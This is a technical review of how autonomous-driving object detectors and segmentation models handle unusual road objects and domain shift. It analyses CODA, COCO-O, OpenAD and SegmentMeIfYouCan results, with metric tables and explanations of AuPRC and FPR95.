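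From a passenger's point of view, the missing boxes are a fault of the model, because a car that does not detect a barrier will hit it whether or not the training labels included barriers. The size of the drop, however, depends on the share of unlisted objects in CODA, which Li and colleagues set when they chose what to include. Traffic facilities such as cones make up most of CODA, so adding them to the training labels would probably remove much of the drop without making the detector any better at finding a sofa in the road.

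For five of the six designs, the version trained on BDD100K has the highest AR on CODA, which Li and colleagues attribute to BDD100K having the longest class list. On the classes missing from SODA10M's list, the BDD100K detectors score between 6.5% and 9.7%. The Waymo detectors score between 4.3% and 7.6%, even though the scoring rules favour them by counting their "vehicle" boxes as possible detections.

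Most strange objects are lost before the detector tries to name them. The team scored the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN on its own. This stage marks regions that may contain an object of any kind, before the detector considers names. With SODA10M training, the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN has a higher AR than the complete detector on ordinary test data (59.7% against 46.9%), but it reaches only 8.1% on CODA. One would expect this result, because training treats unlisted objects as background.

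### Familiar classes in unfamiliar places

Li and colleagues also scored the detectors on only CODA's pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. All three training sets cover these classes, so missing classes cannot explain a drop in these scores. Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M gets 27.2%, against 51.6% on its own test data, a drop of 24 points, or 47%. The average drop for the eighteen detectors is about 20 points.

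Part of the drop must come from the objects themselves, because CODA includes a known class only when the example is unusual, such as an overturned truck. Part may come from the surroundings, because CODA's scenes are from Germany, Singapore and China, while BDD100K and Waymo were recorded on American roads, and the datasets used different cameras. The two effects can't be separated using CODA alone, because it has no labels for the ordinary cars in the same images. If a detector also missed many of those cars, that would point to the surroundings.

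The numbers are also noisy because CODA has fewer than 600 objects of these classes. Very few of them are small, since every AR for small objects in the supplement is a multiple of ten. AR is averaged over ten overlap thresholds, so a single small object would produce this pattern.

*COCO-O*, by Mao, Chen and colleagues, shows how much a detector's accuracy can fall when the style of the images changes but the classes stay the same. It contains 6,782 web images of the 80 COCO classes in six styles that are rare in COCO: bad weather, paintings, handicrafts, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Faster R-CNN, trained on ordinary COCO images, fell from an AP of 37.4 to 16.4, a reported loss of 55.7%. That average exaggerates the problem for driving because it includes styles, such as tattoos and cartoons, that a car doesn't need to recognise. On the images of rain, snow and fog alone, the AP was 25.1,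 a loss of about a third.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAD*, come closer to the situation on CODA. They tested nuScenes-trained detectors on unusual scenes from nuScenes and four other driving datasets, and reported AR separately for classes that do and do not occur in the nuScenes training data. On familiar classes, their strongest conventional detector, Co-DETR with a large Swin network, had an AR of 45.4% in nuScenes scenes and 26.1% in scenes from the other datasets.

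| Test with familiar classes | Detector | Score on data like the training data | Score on the shifted data | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODA, pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles | Cascade R-CNN, trained on SODA10M | AR 51.6 | AR 27.2 | 47% |
| COCO-O, all six styles | Faster R-CNN | AP 37.4 | AP 16.4 | 56% |
| COCO-O, weather only | Faster R-CNN | AP 37.4 | AP 25.1 | 33% |
| OpenAD, other datasets | Co-DETR (Swin-L) | AR 45.4 | AR 26.1 | 42% |

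The metrics and data differ, so only the rough size of the drops is comparable. A detector can lose a third to a half of its score even when the test data contains no new classes. CODA's drop on familiar classes is in the same range, so a change of country and camera could account for most of it, though this comparison does not prove that it did.

Whether this part of the drop is a fault of the model depends on where the vehicle will drive. A manufacturer selling cars in Germany would normally train on German recordings from its own cameras, so testing a Waymo detector on KITTI images measures a mismatch that its customers would never encounter. Bad weather is different because every vehicle eventually encounters it.

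Both benchmarks also bear on whether a better ordinary score helps. Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line through the results of eleven older detectors and found that each additional point of AP on COCO came with about 0.45 points on COCO-O. They then defined the "effective robustness" of a detector f as the distance from that line:

ER(f) = AP on COCO-O − 0.45 × AP on COCO

Faster R-CNN scores −0.41, almost exactly on the line. A detector that gains ten points on COCO should therefore gain four or five on COCO-O. The Waymo group showed the opposite pattern on CODA, so that reversal is not a general consequence of domain shift. It more likely has to do with unlisted classes and box counts, which matter little when the classes are fixed and the metric is AP. Detectors well above the line were there mostly because of more training data, and Mao and colleagues caution that they may have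 seen similar images during training.

Xia and colleagues report less reassuring results. Replacing Co-DETR's smaller network with the large Swin network raised its AR in nuScenes scenes from 38.8% to 45.4%, but lowered it in the other datasets from 28.0% to 26.1%. The gap between nuScenes and the other datasets is far larger for detectors that estimate the position of objects in 3D from camera images. One of them, SparseBEV, had an AR of 61.4% on familiar classes in nuScenes scenes and 7.1% elsewhere. This drop comes from domain shift alone and is as large as any on CODA. Xia and colleagues attribute it to overfitting. A contributing cause may be that judging distance from an image depends on the particular camera and its position on the car.

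All these conventional detectors scored between 0.0% and 0.1% on classes missing from the nuScenes training data. OpenAD requires both the right class name and a good box, so a detector with a fixed class list cannot do better, even if it boxes the object. CODA's main score ignores class names, so it better measures whether a car would notice something in its path.

### Selecting cases against an existing detector

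The pipeline that built the ONCE part of CODA discarded objects that a strong detector had already found. Other detectors that tend to miss the same objects will therefore score low there, partly because of this selection.

The ONCE part of CODA looks harder than the rest. RetinaNet trained on BDD100K has an AR of 10.2% on that part and 12.8% on all of CODA. Since the score pools all objects and 4,413 of the 5,937 are from ONCE, its AR on the KITTI and nuScenes parts works out to about 20%. People chose the objects in those two parts without filtering by a detector. Li and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that their pipeline finds the hardest cases.

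Some of the team's other figures suggest that the filter is only part of the explanation. With the chosen settings, the pipeline proposed 1,522 objects in the ONCE images, but the finished labels contain almost three times as many. Annotators must have added at least about two thirds of the objects by hand, and the filter did not apply to those, although it did affect which scenes the annotators saw.

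The scores on familiar classes don't show the expected effect either. RetinaNet trained on BDD100K scores 30.1% on these classes in the ONCE part and 27.5% in the whole of CODA, even though the pedestrians and cars in the ONCE part were missed by a filtering detector trained to find common classes and so should be especially hard. The overall gap between the parts comes from the unlisted classes, where the parts also differ in object mix, country and camera.

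The filter, itself a Cascade R-CNN, may affect the scores. In all three training groups, the detectors with a proposal stage (Faster R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN and its Swin version) retain a smaller share of their overall CODA score on the ONCE part than the other three designs do. In the Waymo group, for example, Cascade R-CNN (Swin) scores 2.5% on the ONCE part against 5.4% overall, while Deformable DETR scores 5.5% against 7.3%. This would be expected if detectors of similar design miss similar objects, although other differences between the designs could also explain it.

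Because of the selection effect, which comes entirely from the test, an AR of 10% on the ONCE part cannot be read as the chance that a detector will notice the next unusual object on the road. That chance could be considerably higher. Each miss is still real, since a human checked that the object was there and in the way.

### Detectors made for unknown objects

Li and colleagues also tested ORE, an "open-world" detector built on Faster R-CNN that can label a box "unknown". ORE computes an energy for each box, a number that tends to differ between familiar and unfamiliar objects, and compares it with two distributions fitted in advance, one for known objects and one for unknown objects.

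ORE, trained on SODA10M, reached an AR of 8.3% on CODA, the same as Cascade R-CNN. Compared with the Faster R-CNN on which it is based, ORE gained 1.5 points overall but lost 5.4 points on familiar classes. On the unlisted classes, which its "unknown" label is meant to cover, ORE reached 3.4%, while the BDD100K detectors, which have no such label, reached at least 6.5%. This suggests that a longer class list helped more than a method designed to detect unlisted objects, although the training images also differed.

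Even ORE's modest score may be inflated. According to the paper's main text, the team fitted the energy distributions on SODA10M's validation set, but the appendix adds "the whole CODA" to the fitting data. If the appendix is right, the team tested ORE on objects whose labels they had already used to fit it.

The team also tested two few-shot detection methods, FsDet and DeFRCN, which learn a new class from a handful of examples. They gave each method one labelled example of each of CODA's 34 classes and repeated the experiment five times. Ignoring class names, the AR was 4.2% for FsDet and 4.5% for DeFRCN. Both scores are lower than those of all the ordinary detectors, which had seen no CODA examples, so one example per class was evidently too few to teach these methods the new classes.

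### Thousands of labelled examples

A competition held in 2022 shows what happens with more labels. Its dataset, CODA2022, is the extended version of CODA. According to CODA's *Data Usage* page, it has 9,768 images from SODA10M and ONCE, with 80,180 labelled objects in 43 classes. Half of the images form a validation set and half a test set. Annotators labelled every object of the common classes, but objects of other classes only if they could obstruct the road. Because the ordinary cars now have labels, the organisers could use AP alongside AR. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *SDGDet*, list the four scores that the organisers added together:

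- AP on the common classes, with names
- AP on all labelled objects, ignoring names
- AR on all labelled objects, ignoring names
- AR on the corner cases, ignoring names

The organisers allowed participants to train on the validation set. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2022) did so in *1st Place Solution for SSLAD Challenge 2022* and won with a corner-case AR of 80%. The top eight entries all reached at least 71%. The winner was a Cascade R-CNN with a Swin network, the same family that came last among the Waymo detectors on the original CODA, but it had a larger network and far more training images. The design could evidently detect cones and barriers given enough labelled examples.

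The scores of 12.8% and 80%, reached within a year of each other, are not directly comparable. The test images are different, apart from some overlap with the original ONCE part, and may be easier. Training on the validation set also removed several causes of the drop, since it supplied the missing classes and the right cities and cameras. The test set contains 14 classes that the validation set lacks, to imitate the new kinds of object that a vehicle meets after its release. But the score pools all corner cases, so if those 14 classes are rare, as seems likely, a detector could miss every object in them and still get close to 80%.

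Without labels for the unlisted classes, Zhao and colleagues' best sum of the four scores was 2.40 out of a possible 4. Training on the validation labels raised it to 3.07, and further training on images the detector had labelled itself raised it to 3.09. The sum includes scores on ordinary objects, so it does not isolate the gain on corner cases.

One of their improvements came from renaming a class, not from better perception. They noticed that objects labelled as trams in SODA10M are labelled as buses in CODA. Renaming the boxes raised their sum on the validation set from 2.33 to 2.46, nearly as much as the 0.16 gained by training on 100,000 additional unlabelled images. To anyone who saw only the score, the mismatch in labels would have looked like a weakness of the detector.

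Xu and colleagues, who came third, found that the validation labels were incomplete. Training on them directly gave a corner-case AR of 71%. They used the detector to label unlisted objects in SODA10M images and trained it on those labels too, which raised the AR to 75%. Combining three models added another point.

### Newer detectors

The competition closed on 31 December 2023, according to its scoring server's page, SSLAD2022's *ECCV 2022 Workshop SSLAD Track 3* (2022). Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the original experiment with detectors from 2025 or 2026, so the 12.8% reflects the detectors of 2022 and may be well below what current ones would achieve.

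More recent work uses CODA images for other purposes, especially to test models that answer questions about a scene in words. *VLM-C4L* (2025) tests object detectors, but on weather and light instead of strange objects. It used vision-language models to pick 2,509 foggy images and 1,202 images with glare from CODA, then tested Waymo-trained detectors on them. The resulting scores are labeled CODA but measure domain shift.

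Anyone rerunning the test would also have to decide on a class list. Many current detectors take class names as text, so a tester could type in "traffic cone" and "barrier". Xia and colleagues tested six detectors that do not depend on a driving dataset's fixed class list. On classes missing from the nuScenes training data, these detectors had an AR of only 1% to 10%, although this score is stricter than CODA's main score because OpenAD also requires the correct class name. To be comparable with the 2022 result, a new test would have to report separate results for objects whose classes were on the tester's list and objects whose classes were not.

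## How well do segmentation models find unknown objects on the road?

An object detector can leave an unknown object without a box, but a segmentation model always gives it a wrong label. Finding such objects therefore requires a separate anomaly score for each pixel. On SegmentMeIfYouCan, the best AuPRC rose between 2021 and 2026 from 85.5% to 96.6% on RoadAnomaly21 and from 85.1% to 95.3% on RoadObstacle21. AuPRC is computed over pixels, so small obstacles hardly affect it.

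### Mean IoU and unknown objects

Mean IoU on Cityscapes counts only pixels of the 19 evaluated classes, so a model could score 100% and still mislabel every unknown object. In practice, too, accuracy on known classes is a poor predictor of how well a method detects unknown objects. Chan and colleagues ran four anomaly detection methods on the same network design, which had a mean IoU of 90.3% on the Cityscapes validation images. Their AuPRC on RoadAnomaly21 ranged from 20.0% to 56.4%. A fifth method used a network with a mean IoU of only 79.9% and reached an AuPRC of 52.3%, higher than three of the four.

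Blum and colleagues report mean IoU next to the anomaly scores on Fishyscapes to check whether a method's anomaly detection makes its ordinary segmentation worse. This can happen when a method retrains the network. In *RbA*, Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2023) name it as a weakness of earlier work.

### Softmax confidence

The simplest anomaly score for a pixel z uses only the class probabilities p that the network already computes:

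s(z) = 1 − max p(c, z), taken over all classes c

The tiger pixel that the model gave a 92% probability of being "person" has an anomaly score of 0.08. A kerb pixel with probabilities of 55% for road and 45% for pavement has a score of 0.45. Any threshold low enough to flag the tiger pixel also flags the kerb pixel.

ODIN, a refinement from image classification, divides the raw class scores by a constant before the softmax and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. Other variants drop the softmax and use the largest raw score, which keeps the information that a pixel matches every class badly. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) lists results for these variants. On RoadAnomaly, softmax confidence has an AuPRC of 20.6%, the largest raw score 24.4%, and a version that also rescales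 the raw scores 25.8%. The gains are larger on the public Fishyscapes Lost & Found images, where the same three methods score 6.0%, 18.8% and 36.6%.

### Uncertainty estimates

Bayesian methods estimate how much a prediction depends on the particular network that training produced. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network many times with random parts switched off, while an ensemble runs several networks trained from different random starting weights. The anomaly score is the mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual runs.

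If every run gives a pixel 50% building and 50% vegetation, the average is also 50/50, so the two entropies are equal and the score is zero, even though the pixel is ambiguous. If half the runs answer "building" with certainty and the other half "vegetation", the average is still 50/50, but each run has zero entropy, so the score is ln 2, or 0.69. The method works only if the runs disagree about unknown objects, because the score is also zero when they all label the tiger "person" with certainty.

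Two related methods use the network's internal features instead of its output. The Mahalanobis method fits a normal distribution to the features of each Cityscapes class and measures how far a pixel's features lie from the nearest one. Learned embedding density fits a more flexible distribution to the training images' features and flags pixels whose features are improbable under it. Both can flag an ordinary gravel road, because Cityscapes has few gravel roads.

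### Image resynthesis

Image resynthesis uses wrong labels as evidence of unknown objects. A generative network draws a street scene from the predicted label map alone. If the map labels a tiger as "person", the network draws something like a person. Another network, trained to find meaningful differences, then compares the drawing with the photograph. SynBoost also gives this comparison network the softmax uncertainty.

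Lis and colleagues introduced road inpainting in 2020, together with their obstacle images. The method needs the road's location in advance but no label map of the objects. It erases one patch of road after another, fills each from its surroundings and compares the result with the original. The filled-in patch looks like road, so a box that stood there shows up as a difference.

### Outlier exposure

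Outlier exposure means training the model on images of unrelated objects so that it learns to flag what it does not know. The version that Chan and colleagues tested, called maximised entropy, starts from a finished Cityscapes network and briefly retrains it on a mixture of two losses:

L = (1 − λ) · L_in + λ · L_out

L_in is the usual classification loss on Cityscapes. L_out applies to COCO images that contain none of the Cityscapes classes and averages the negative log-probability over all 19 classes, so it is smallest when each class gets a probability of 1/19. The anomaly score is the entropy of the 19 probabilities. The earlier tiger pixel has an entropy of about 0.46, and retraining is meant to raise the entropy of such pixels towards the maximum of ln 19, or about 2.94.

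A void classifier is a cheaper variant. It adds a twentieth class and trains it on the regions that the Cityscapes annotators marked void.

### The 2021 results

Chan and colleagues tested eleven of these methods in SegmentMeIfYouCan, but not the two based on the largest raw score. All figures are percentages.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 AuPRC | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AuPRC | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 component-wise F1 |
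|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| ODIN | 33.1 | 71.7 | 21.2 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9 | 69.5 | 3.7 | 50.6 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble | 17.7 | 91.1 | 1.1 | 77.2 | 1.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0 | 87.0 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 5.5 |
| Embedding density | 37.5 | 70.8 | 0.8 | 46.4 | 2.4 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 25.9 | 37.2 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| Road inpainting | – | – | 52.6 | 47.1 | 40.2 |
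| SynBoost | 56.4 | 61.9 | 70.3 | 3.1 | 40.4 |
| Void classifier | 36.8 | 63.5 | 9.2 | 41.5 | 5.9 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 | 54.2 |

Random guessing gives an AuPRC of about 14% on RoadAnomaly21. Softmax confidence scored twice that, and the ensemble scored barely above guessing. At the threshold that caught 95% of the anomalous pixels, softmax confidence also flagged 72% of the normal ones. Monte Carlo dropout did no better overall than softmax confidence, but the comparison is not quite fair because dropout ran on an older network with a mean IoU of 80.3%.

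The variety of road surfaces in RoadObstacle21 lowered the scores of the two feature methods. When Chan and colleagues scored each surface separately, the Mahalanobis method had an AuPRC of 84.7% on grey asphalt and 83.6% on brick, but 13.9% on a wet road reflecting the sun. Its AuPRC on all surfaces together was 20.9%, lower than on six of the seven surfaces individually. The method probably assigns higher anomaly scores on some surfaces than on others, so that ordinary wet road outranks real obstacles on asphalt. A vehicle that uses one threshold everywhere would have the same problem.

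Maximised entropy scored highest by a wide margin, though its mean IoU was one point lower (89.3% instead of 90.3%). The choice of training outliers seems to matter, since the void classifier also trains on stand-ins for unknown objects and scored far lower. Results by type of object suggest the same. On RoadAnomaly21, maximised entropy had an AuPRC of 92.2% on images in which animals are the only anomalies, 79.0% on vehicles such as rickshaws and jet skis, and 51.6% on other objects such as cones and tents, though there were only 11 images of those. It trains on COCO images, which include ten animal classes. Softmax confidence, which uses no COCO images, did slightly worse on animals than on vehicles. Outlier exposure may therefore partly teach models to recognise animals rather than unfamiliar objects in general.

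### Rejecting whole masks

Nayal and colleagues argue that scoring each pixel separately produces ragged predictions that don't capture whole objects. Since 2023, many methods have instead started from Mask2Former, a segmentation network that predicts about 100 masks per image. Each mask has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel and one set of class probabilities for the whole mask.

A pixel's support for a class is the sum, over all masks, of the mask's value at that pixel times the mask's probability for that class. The basic anomaly score, which Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) use in *LARAD* to mark suspicious regions, is one minus the largest support. On clear road, one mask might have a value of 0.97 and a 99% probability of being road, so the anomaly score is about 0.04. If the road mask has a hole where a mattress lies, and no class has a support above 0.15 there, the score is at least 0.85.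 Unlike softmax probabilities, which must sum to one, the masks can all be close to zero at the same pixel, so the model can leave that pixel unassigned. The method misses the mattress if the road mask covers it.

Changing the network is not enough by itself. According to *Unmasking Anomalies in Road Scene Segmentation* (2023), which introduced a modified network called Mask2Anomaly, plain softmax confidence on top of Mask2Former gives poor results. In Yan and Elger's comparison, RbA, the method of Nayal and colleagues, reaches an AuPRC of 78.5% on RoadAnomaly without outlier images and 85.4% with them. The outlier images account for only about seven points of the improvement over softmax confidence on an older network, which reaches 20.6%.

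They also require little training. The supplement to *RbA* (2023) describes retraining about 0.2% of the model's parameters for 2,000 steps, with objects from 300 COCO samples. Each Cityscapes image had a 10% chance of having one of these objects pasted in.

Maskomaly requires no retraining. It lowers a pixel's anomaly score where a mask with a confident class covers the pixel, and raises the score where one of four particular masks responds. Trials showed that these four, masks 31, 32, 49 and 83, tend to respond to unusual objects. The numbers apply to one trained network, so anyone who trains a new one would presumably have to search for such masks again.

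### Features from large pretrained models

Most recent methods also use a model pretrained on a far larger and more varied collection of images than any driving dataset. LARAD builds its segmentation network on DINOv2, which learned general visual features from unlabelled images. Mu and colleagues freeze this network after training it on road scenes, then add a small branch that processes only the regions with a high anomaly score.

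They trained the branch on images with pasted COCO objects, a set called KITTI-AR, and over 6,000 images they made by moving objects that already occur in Cityscapes, such as bins, onto the road. They argue that a model trained on pasted COCO objects learns to look for unfamiliar texture and so overlooks a traffic cone in the middle of the lane. The AuPRC on RoadAnomaly rose from 89.4% with COCO objects alone to 92.1% with KITTI-AR and 94.1% with the moved objects. These gains fit their argument, but the last one is two percentage points on 60 images, and they did not separately test familiar objects in the wrong place.

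Other methods attach the pretrained model as a second stage. In *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) turn anomaly scores into boxes and pass them to SAM, a model that cuts out the object in each box. In *OoDDINO*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around objects described in words. They argue that a single threshold for a whole image causes false alarms in the background if it is low and leaves holes in the object if it is high, so their system predicts two thresholds for each image, one for inside the boxes and one for outside.

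Researchers use CLIP, which matches images with text, mostly to reduce false alarms. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adapts Mask2Former's features to CLIP's representations of the known class names, so that background regions fit a known class better. Yan and Elger look for gaps in the predicted road surface and run CLIP on each one. If CLIP assigns a gap to one of the 19 Cityscapes classes with more than 80% confidence, they treat it as a known object, and otherwise as an anomaly.

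### Scores in 2025 and 2026

SegmentMeIfYouCan's organisers compute the scores from hidden labels. The table gives their 2021 result for maximised entropy and later results that Mu and colleagues list.

| Method | Year | RoadAnomaly21 AuPRC | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AuPRC | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised entropy | 2021 | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |
| RbA | 2023 | 90.9 | 11.6 | 91.8 | 0.5 |
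| Mask2Anomaly | 2023 | 88.7 | 14.6 | 93.3 | 0.2 |
| UNO | 2024 | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 2024 | 91.9 | 4.9 | 95.3 | 0.07 |
| OoDDINO | 2025 | 85.6 | 7.7 | 94.5 | 0.05 |
| UEM | 2025 | 95.6 | 4.7 | 94.4 | 0.1 |
| PixOOD | 2026 | 68.9 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 0.3 |
| LARAD | 2026 | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |

Methods had made most of their gains on RoadAnomaly21 by 2024. LARAD is 0.3 points ahead of UNO in AuPRC and behind it in FPR95, but the test set has only 100 images, so neither difference means much. On RoadObstacle21, LARAD has a lower AuPRC than six older methods in the table, and no method leads on both datasets.

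Yan and Elger also report SegmentMeIfYouCan scores, with an AuPRC of 92.9% for anomalies and 93.2% for obstacles. These come from their own runs on the 10 anomaly and 30 obstacle images in the public validation sets, so they do not belong in the table above. The obstacle validation images are much easier than the test set. All eleven methods from 2021 scored higher on them than on the test set, and road inpainting had an AuPRC of 90.4% on the validation images against 52.6% on the test images.

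Researchers have the labels for RoadAnomaly and the public part of Fishyscapes, so they compute their own scores. The next table combines the comparisons by Mu and colleagues and by Yan and Elger.

| Method | RoadAnomaly AuPRC | RoadAnomaly FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found AuPRC | Fishyscapes Lost & Found FPR95 | Fishyscapes Static AuPRC | Fishyscapes Static FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 20.6 | 68.4 | 6.0 | 45.6 | 14.2 | 34.1 |
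| Yan and Elger (2026) | 75.6 | 28.9 | 75.0 | 11.2 | 65.4 | 31.6 |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 87.1 | 4.8 | – | – | – | – |
| UEM (2025) | 92.9 | 9.0 | – | – | – | – |
| PixOOD (2026) | 96.4 | 4.3 | 93.6 | 0.5 | – | – |
| LARAD (2026) | 94.1 | 4.0 | 77.8 | 11.6 | 98.0 | 0.04 |

These numbers are less trustworthy because teams that compute their own scores can adjust their methods to improve them, and Mu and colleagues compared different versions of LARAD on RoadAnomaly itself. The Fishyscapes results are also inconsistent. For Mask2Anomaly on Lost & Found, Mu and colleagues report an AuPRC of 46.0%, while Yan and Elger report 69.4%. The most likely explanation is that one figure comes from the hidden test set and the other from the 100 public images. If so, the comparison by Mu and colleagues mixes results from the two sets, and PixOOD's 93.6% could come from either.

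Some errors on these datasets also depend on the labelling rules. Mu and colleagues show two false alarms by LARAD, a carriage and some distant mountains. Neither would count as an error on RoadAnomaly21, which includes carriages among its anomalous vehicles and labels background mountains as void, leaving them out of the scoring.

### What an FPR95 of 0.8% means

An FPR95 of 0.8% sounds as though false alarms were almost gone. But in RoadObstacle21 only 0.12% of all pixels are obstacle, while 39.08% are normal road, and the rest do not count. When maximised entropy catches 95% of the obstacle pixels:

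- correctly flagged pixels make up 0.95 × 0.12%, or 0.114% of the image
- wrongly flagged pixels make up 0.008 × 39.08%, or 0.313% of the image

About 27% of the flagged pixels belong to obstacles (0.114/(0.114 + 0.313)). In an average image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, about 2,400 flagged pixels show an obstacle and 6,500 show ordinary road.

In RoadAnomaly21, 13.83% of the pixels are anomalous and 82.17% are normal. Maximised entropy has an FPR95 of 15% there, but the same calculation shows that only 52% of the pixels it flags at that threshold are anomalous. An FPR95 therefore means little without the share of anomalous pixels, which is far lower on most real roads than in either dataset.

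Newer methods produce far fewer false positives. MultiShiftSeg and LARAD both reach an FPR95 of 0.07% on RoadObstacle21, which means about 81% of the pixels they flag belong to obstacles. This is probably the most important improvement since 2021, because a car that brakes for empty road is also a hazard.

All these figures assume a well-chosen threshold. FPR95 uses the threshold that catches exactly 95% of the labelled anomaly pixels, and by default the organisers count whole regions using the threshold that gives the best pixel score on the test labels. A vehicle has to fix its threshold beforehand, without labels for the road ahead.

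### Missed obstacles, size and distance

Maximised entropy had an AuPRC of 85.1% on RoadObstacle21, but at the most lenient overlap threshold, 0.25, it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles (35%) and marked 151 false regions. It missed 177 obstacles at a threshold of 0.5 and 247 at 0.75. Road inpainting missed only 79 at the 0.25 threshold, fewer than any other 2021 method, but it marked 580 false regions in 327 images.

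This count of misses can include obstacles that a model partly detected. If the model marks a fifth of a crate, the crate counts as missed, although a car might well brake for it. The scoring can also favour a model, because the organisers' default procedure deletes every predicted region smaller than 50 pixels. For maximised entropy at a threshold of 0.5, the deletion reduces false regions from 758 to 158 and leaves the number of missed obstacles at 177.

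A method can have a high AuPRC and still miss so many obstacles because the obstacles differ enormously in size. The smallest covers 18 pixels and the largest 77,435, roughly a tenth of all obstacle pixels in the dataset. FPR95 can also hide missed obstacles. A method can leave out 5% of the obstacle pixels, or about 40,000, and still meet the 95% condition, which is enough to miss a hundred obstacles of 400 pixels each.

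Chan and colleagues sorted the obstacles into eight groups by size and found that predictions overlap more with larger objects. The objects in which a method flagged no pixels were mostly small. Size does not explain every miss, however, because maximised entropy still missed 85 of 262 objects at the lenient threshold in RoadAnomaly21, where objects take up about 40 times as much of the image on average.

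Objects that look small in a car's camera image are mostly far away. An object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so its area falls with the square of the distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a box 30 cm wide and high covers about 460 pixels at 28 m, roughly the stopping distance from 50 km/h on a dry road. At 83 m, roughly the stopping distance from 100 km/h, it covers about 50. A model that finds the box only once it covers a few hundred pixels therefore finds it early enough at 50 km/h in town, but too late at 100 km/h on a country road.

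Chan and colleagues also ran their methods on another dataset, whose obstacles take up 0.03% of the image on average, about a third of the average in RoadObstacle21. Every method they report on it missed more than 1,000 of the 1,203 obstacles at the lenient threshold. The images are deliberately dark and blurry because the dataset is meant for cameras combined with lidar, so the obstacles' small size explains only part of this result.

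It is harder to tell how well current methods detect small obstacles. Mu and colleagues and Yan and Elger use only pixel measures in their comparisons, so their results don't show how many of the 388 obstacles LARAD or MultiShiftSeg would miss. Mu and colleagues say LARAD is less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles, and they attribute its weak score on Fishyscapes Lost & Found to its reliance on the layout of the scene. Image resolution may also contribute, since they resize images to 1024 by 1024 pixels and the Fishyscapes originals are twice as wide.

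Separating unknown objects from one another is even harder. *OoDIS* (2024) extends several of these benchmarks to test whether a method can draw an outline or a box around each unknown object, and found both tasks unsolved.

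## Does a good score on one anomaly dataset carry over to another?

The best AuPRC on each half of SegmentMeIfYouCan is now above 95%, but results on other datasets suggest that much of this performance is specific to the benchmark's 427 images. Mask2Anomaly, for example, drops from 88.7% on RoadAnomaly21 to 60.7% on a 2025 dataset that includes bad weather, and the first methods transferred from cameras to lidar scored below 7%. However, some gaps between datasets come from how AuPRC works or from the rules about which pixels count.

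### What the share of anomalous pixels does to AuPRC

The share of anomalous pixels sets the AuPRC of a guess, but it also affects the scores of good models, since precision depends on it at every threshold:

precision = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f)

Here π is the share of anomalous pixels, r the recall and f the share of normal pixels that the model wrongly flags. Suppose a model finds 80% of the anomalous pixels and flags 1% of the normal ones, whatever the dataset. The pixel counts of Chan and colleagues then give:

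| Dataset | Share of anomalous pixels | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 14.4% | 93% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 0.8% | 39% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.3% | 20% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, public images | 0.3% | 18% |

The model separates anomalous from normal pixels equally well in all four rows. AuPRC averages precision over the levels of recall, so it falls when precision falls. Dividing each score by the guessing level does not make scores comparable across datasets, because a perfect model scores 7 times the guessing level on RoadAnomaly21 and more than 300 times on RoadObstacle21. It is safer to compare FPR95, which does not depend on the share of anomalous pixels, or the order of the methods on each dataset, which depends on it little.

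### Ten methods on four datasets

Chan and colleagues ran ten of their eleven methods on all four of these datasets. The table gives the AuPRC, in per cent, for six of them.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 14.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Softmax confidence | 28.0 | 5.6 | 15.7 | 30.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0 | 32.9 | 20.9 | 55.0 |
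| Embedding density | 37.5 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 61.7 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 5.1 | 37.2 | 57.1 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 64.9 | 70.3 | 81.8 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 | 44.3 | 85.1 | 77.9 |

Learned embedding density has an AuPRC of 61.7% on LostAndFound-NoKnown but only 0.8% on RoadObstacle21. Both datasets are evaluated only on road pixels, and their shares of anomalous pixels differ by a factor of about 2.5, which is far too little to explain the gap in AuPRC. The method's FPR95 also rises, from 10.4% to 46.4%. The varied road surfaces in RoadObstacle21 are the likely reason for the worse results, and they also hurt the Mahalanobis method.

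Embedding density did poorly on RoadObstacle21 because it responded to unfamiliar road as well as to obstacles. At the lenient overlap threshold, it missed 145 of the 388 obstacles, slightly more than the 136 that maximised entropy missed. But it marked 10,972 false regions, about 34 per image, while maximised entropy marked 151.

The average precision of maximised entropy falls from 85.5% on RoadAnomaly21 to 44.3% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. The smaller share of anomalous pixels explains only part of the drop, because FPR95, which doesn't depend on that share, also worsens from 15.0% to 37.7%. The objects are also much smaller, covering 0.13% of the image on average, compared with 4.12% in RoadAnomaly21. The type of object probably matters too, since maximised entropy does best on animals, the most common anomalies in RoadAnomaly21, while Lost & Found mostly has cargo, toys and other loose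 items.

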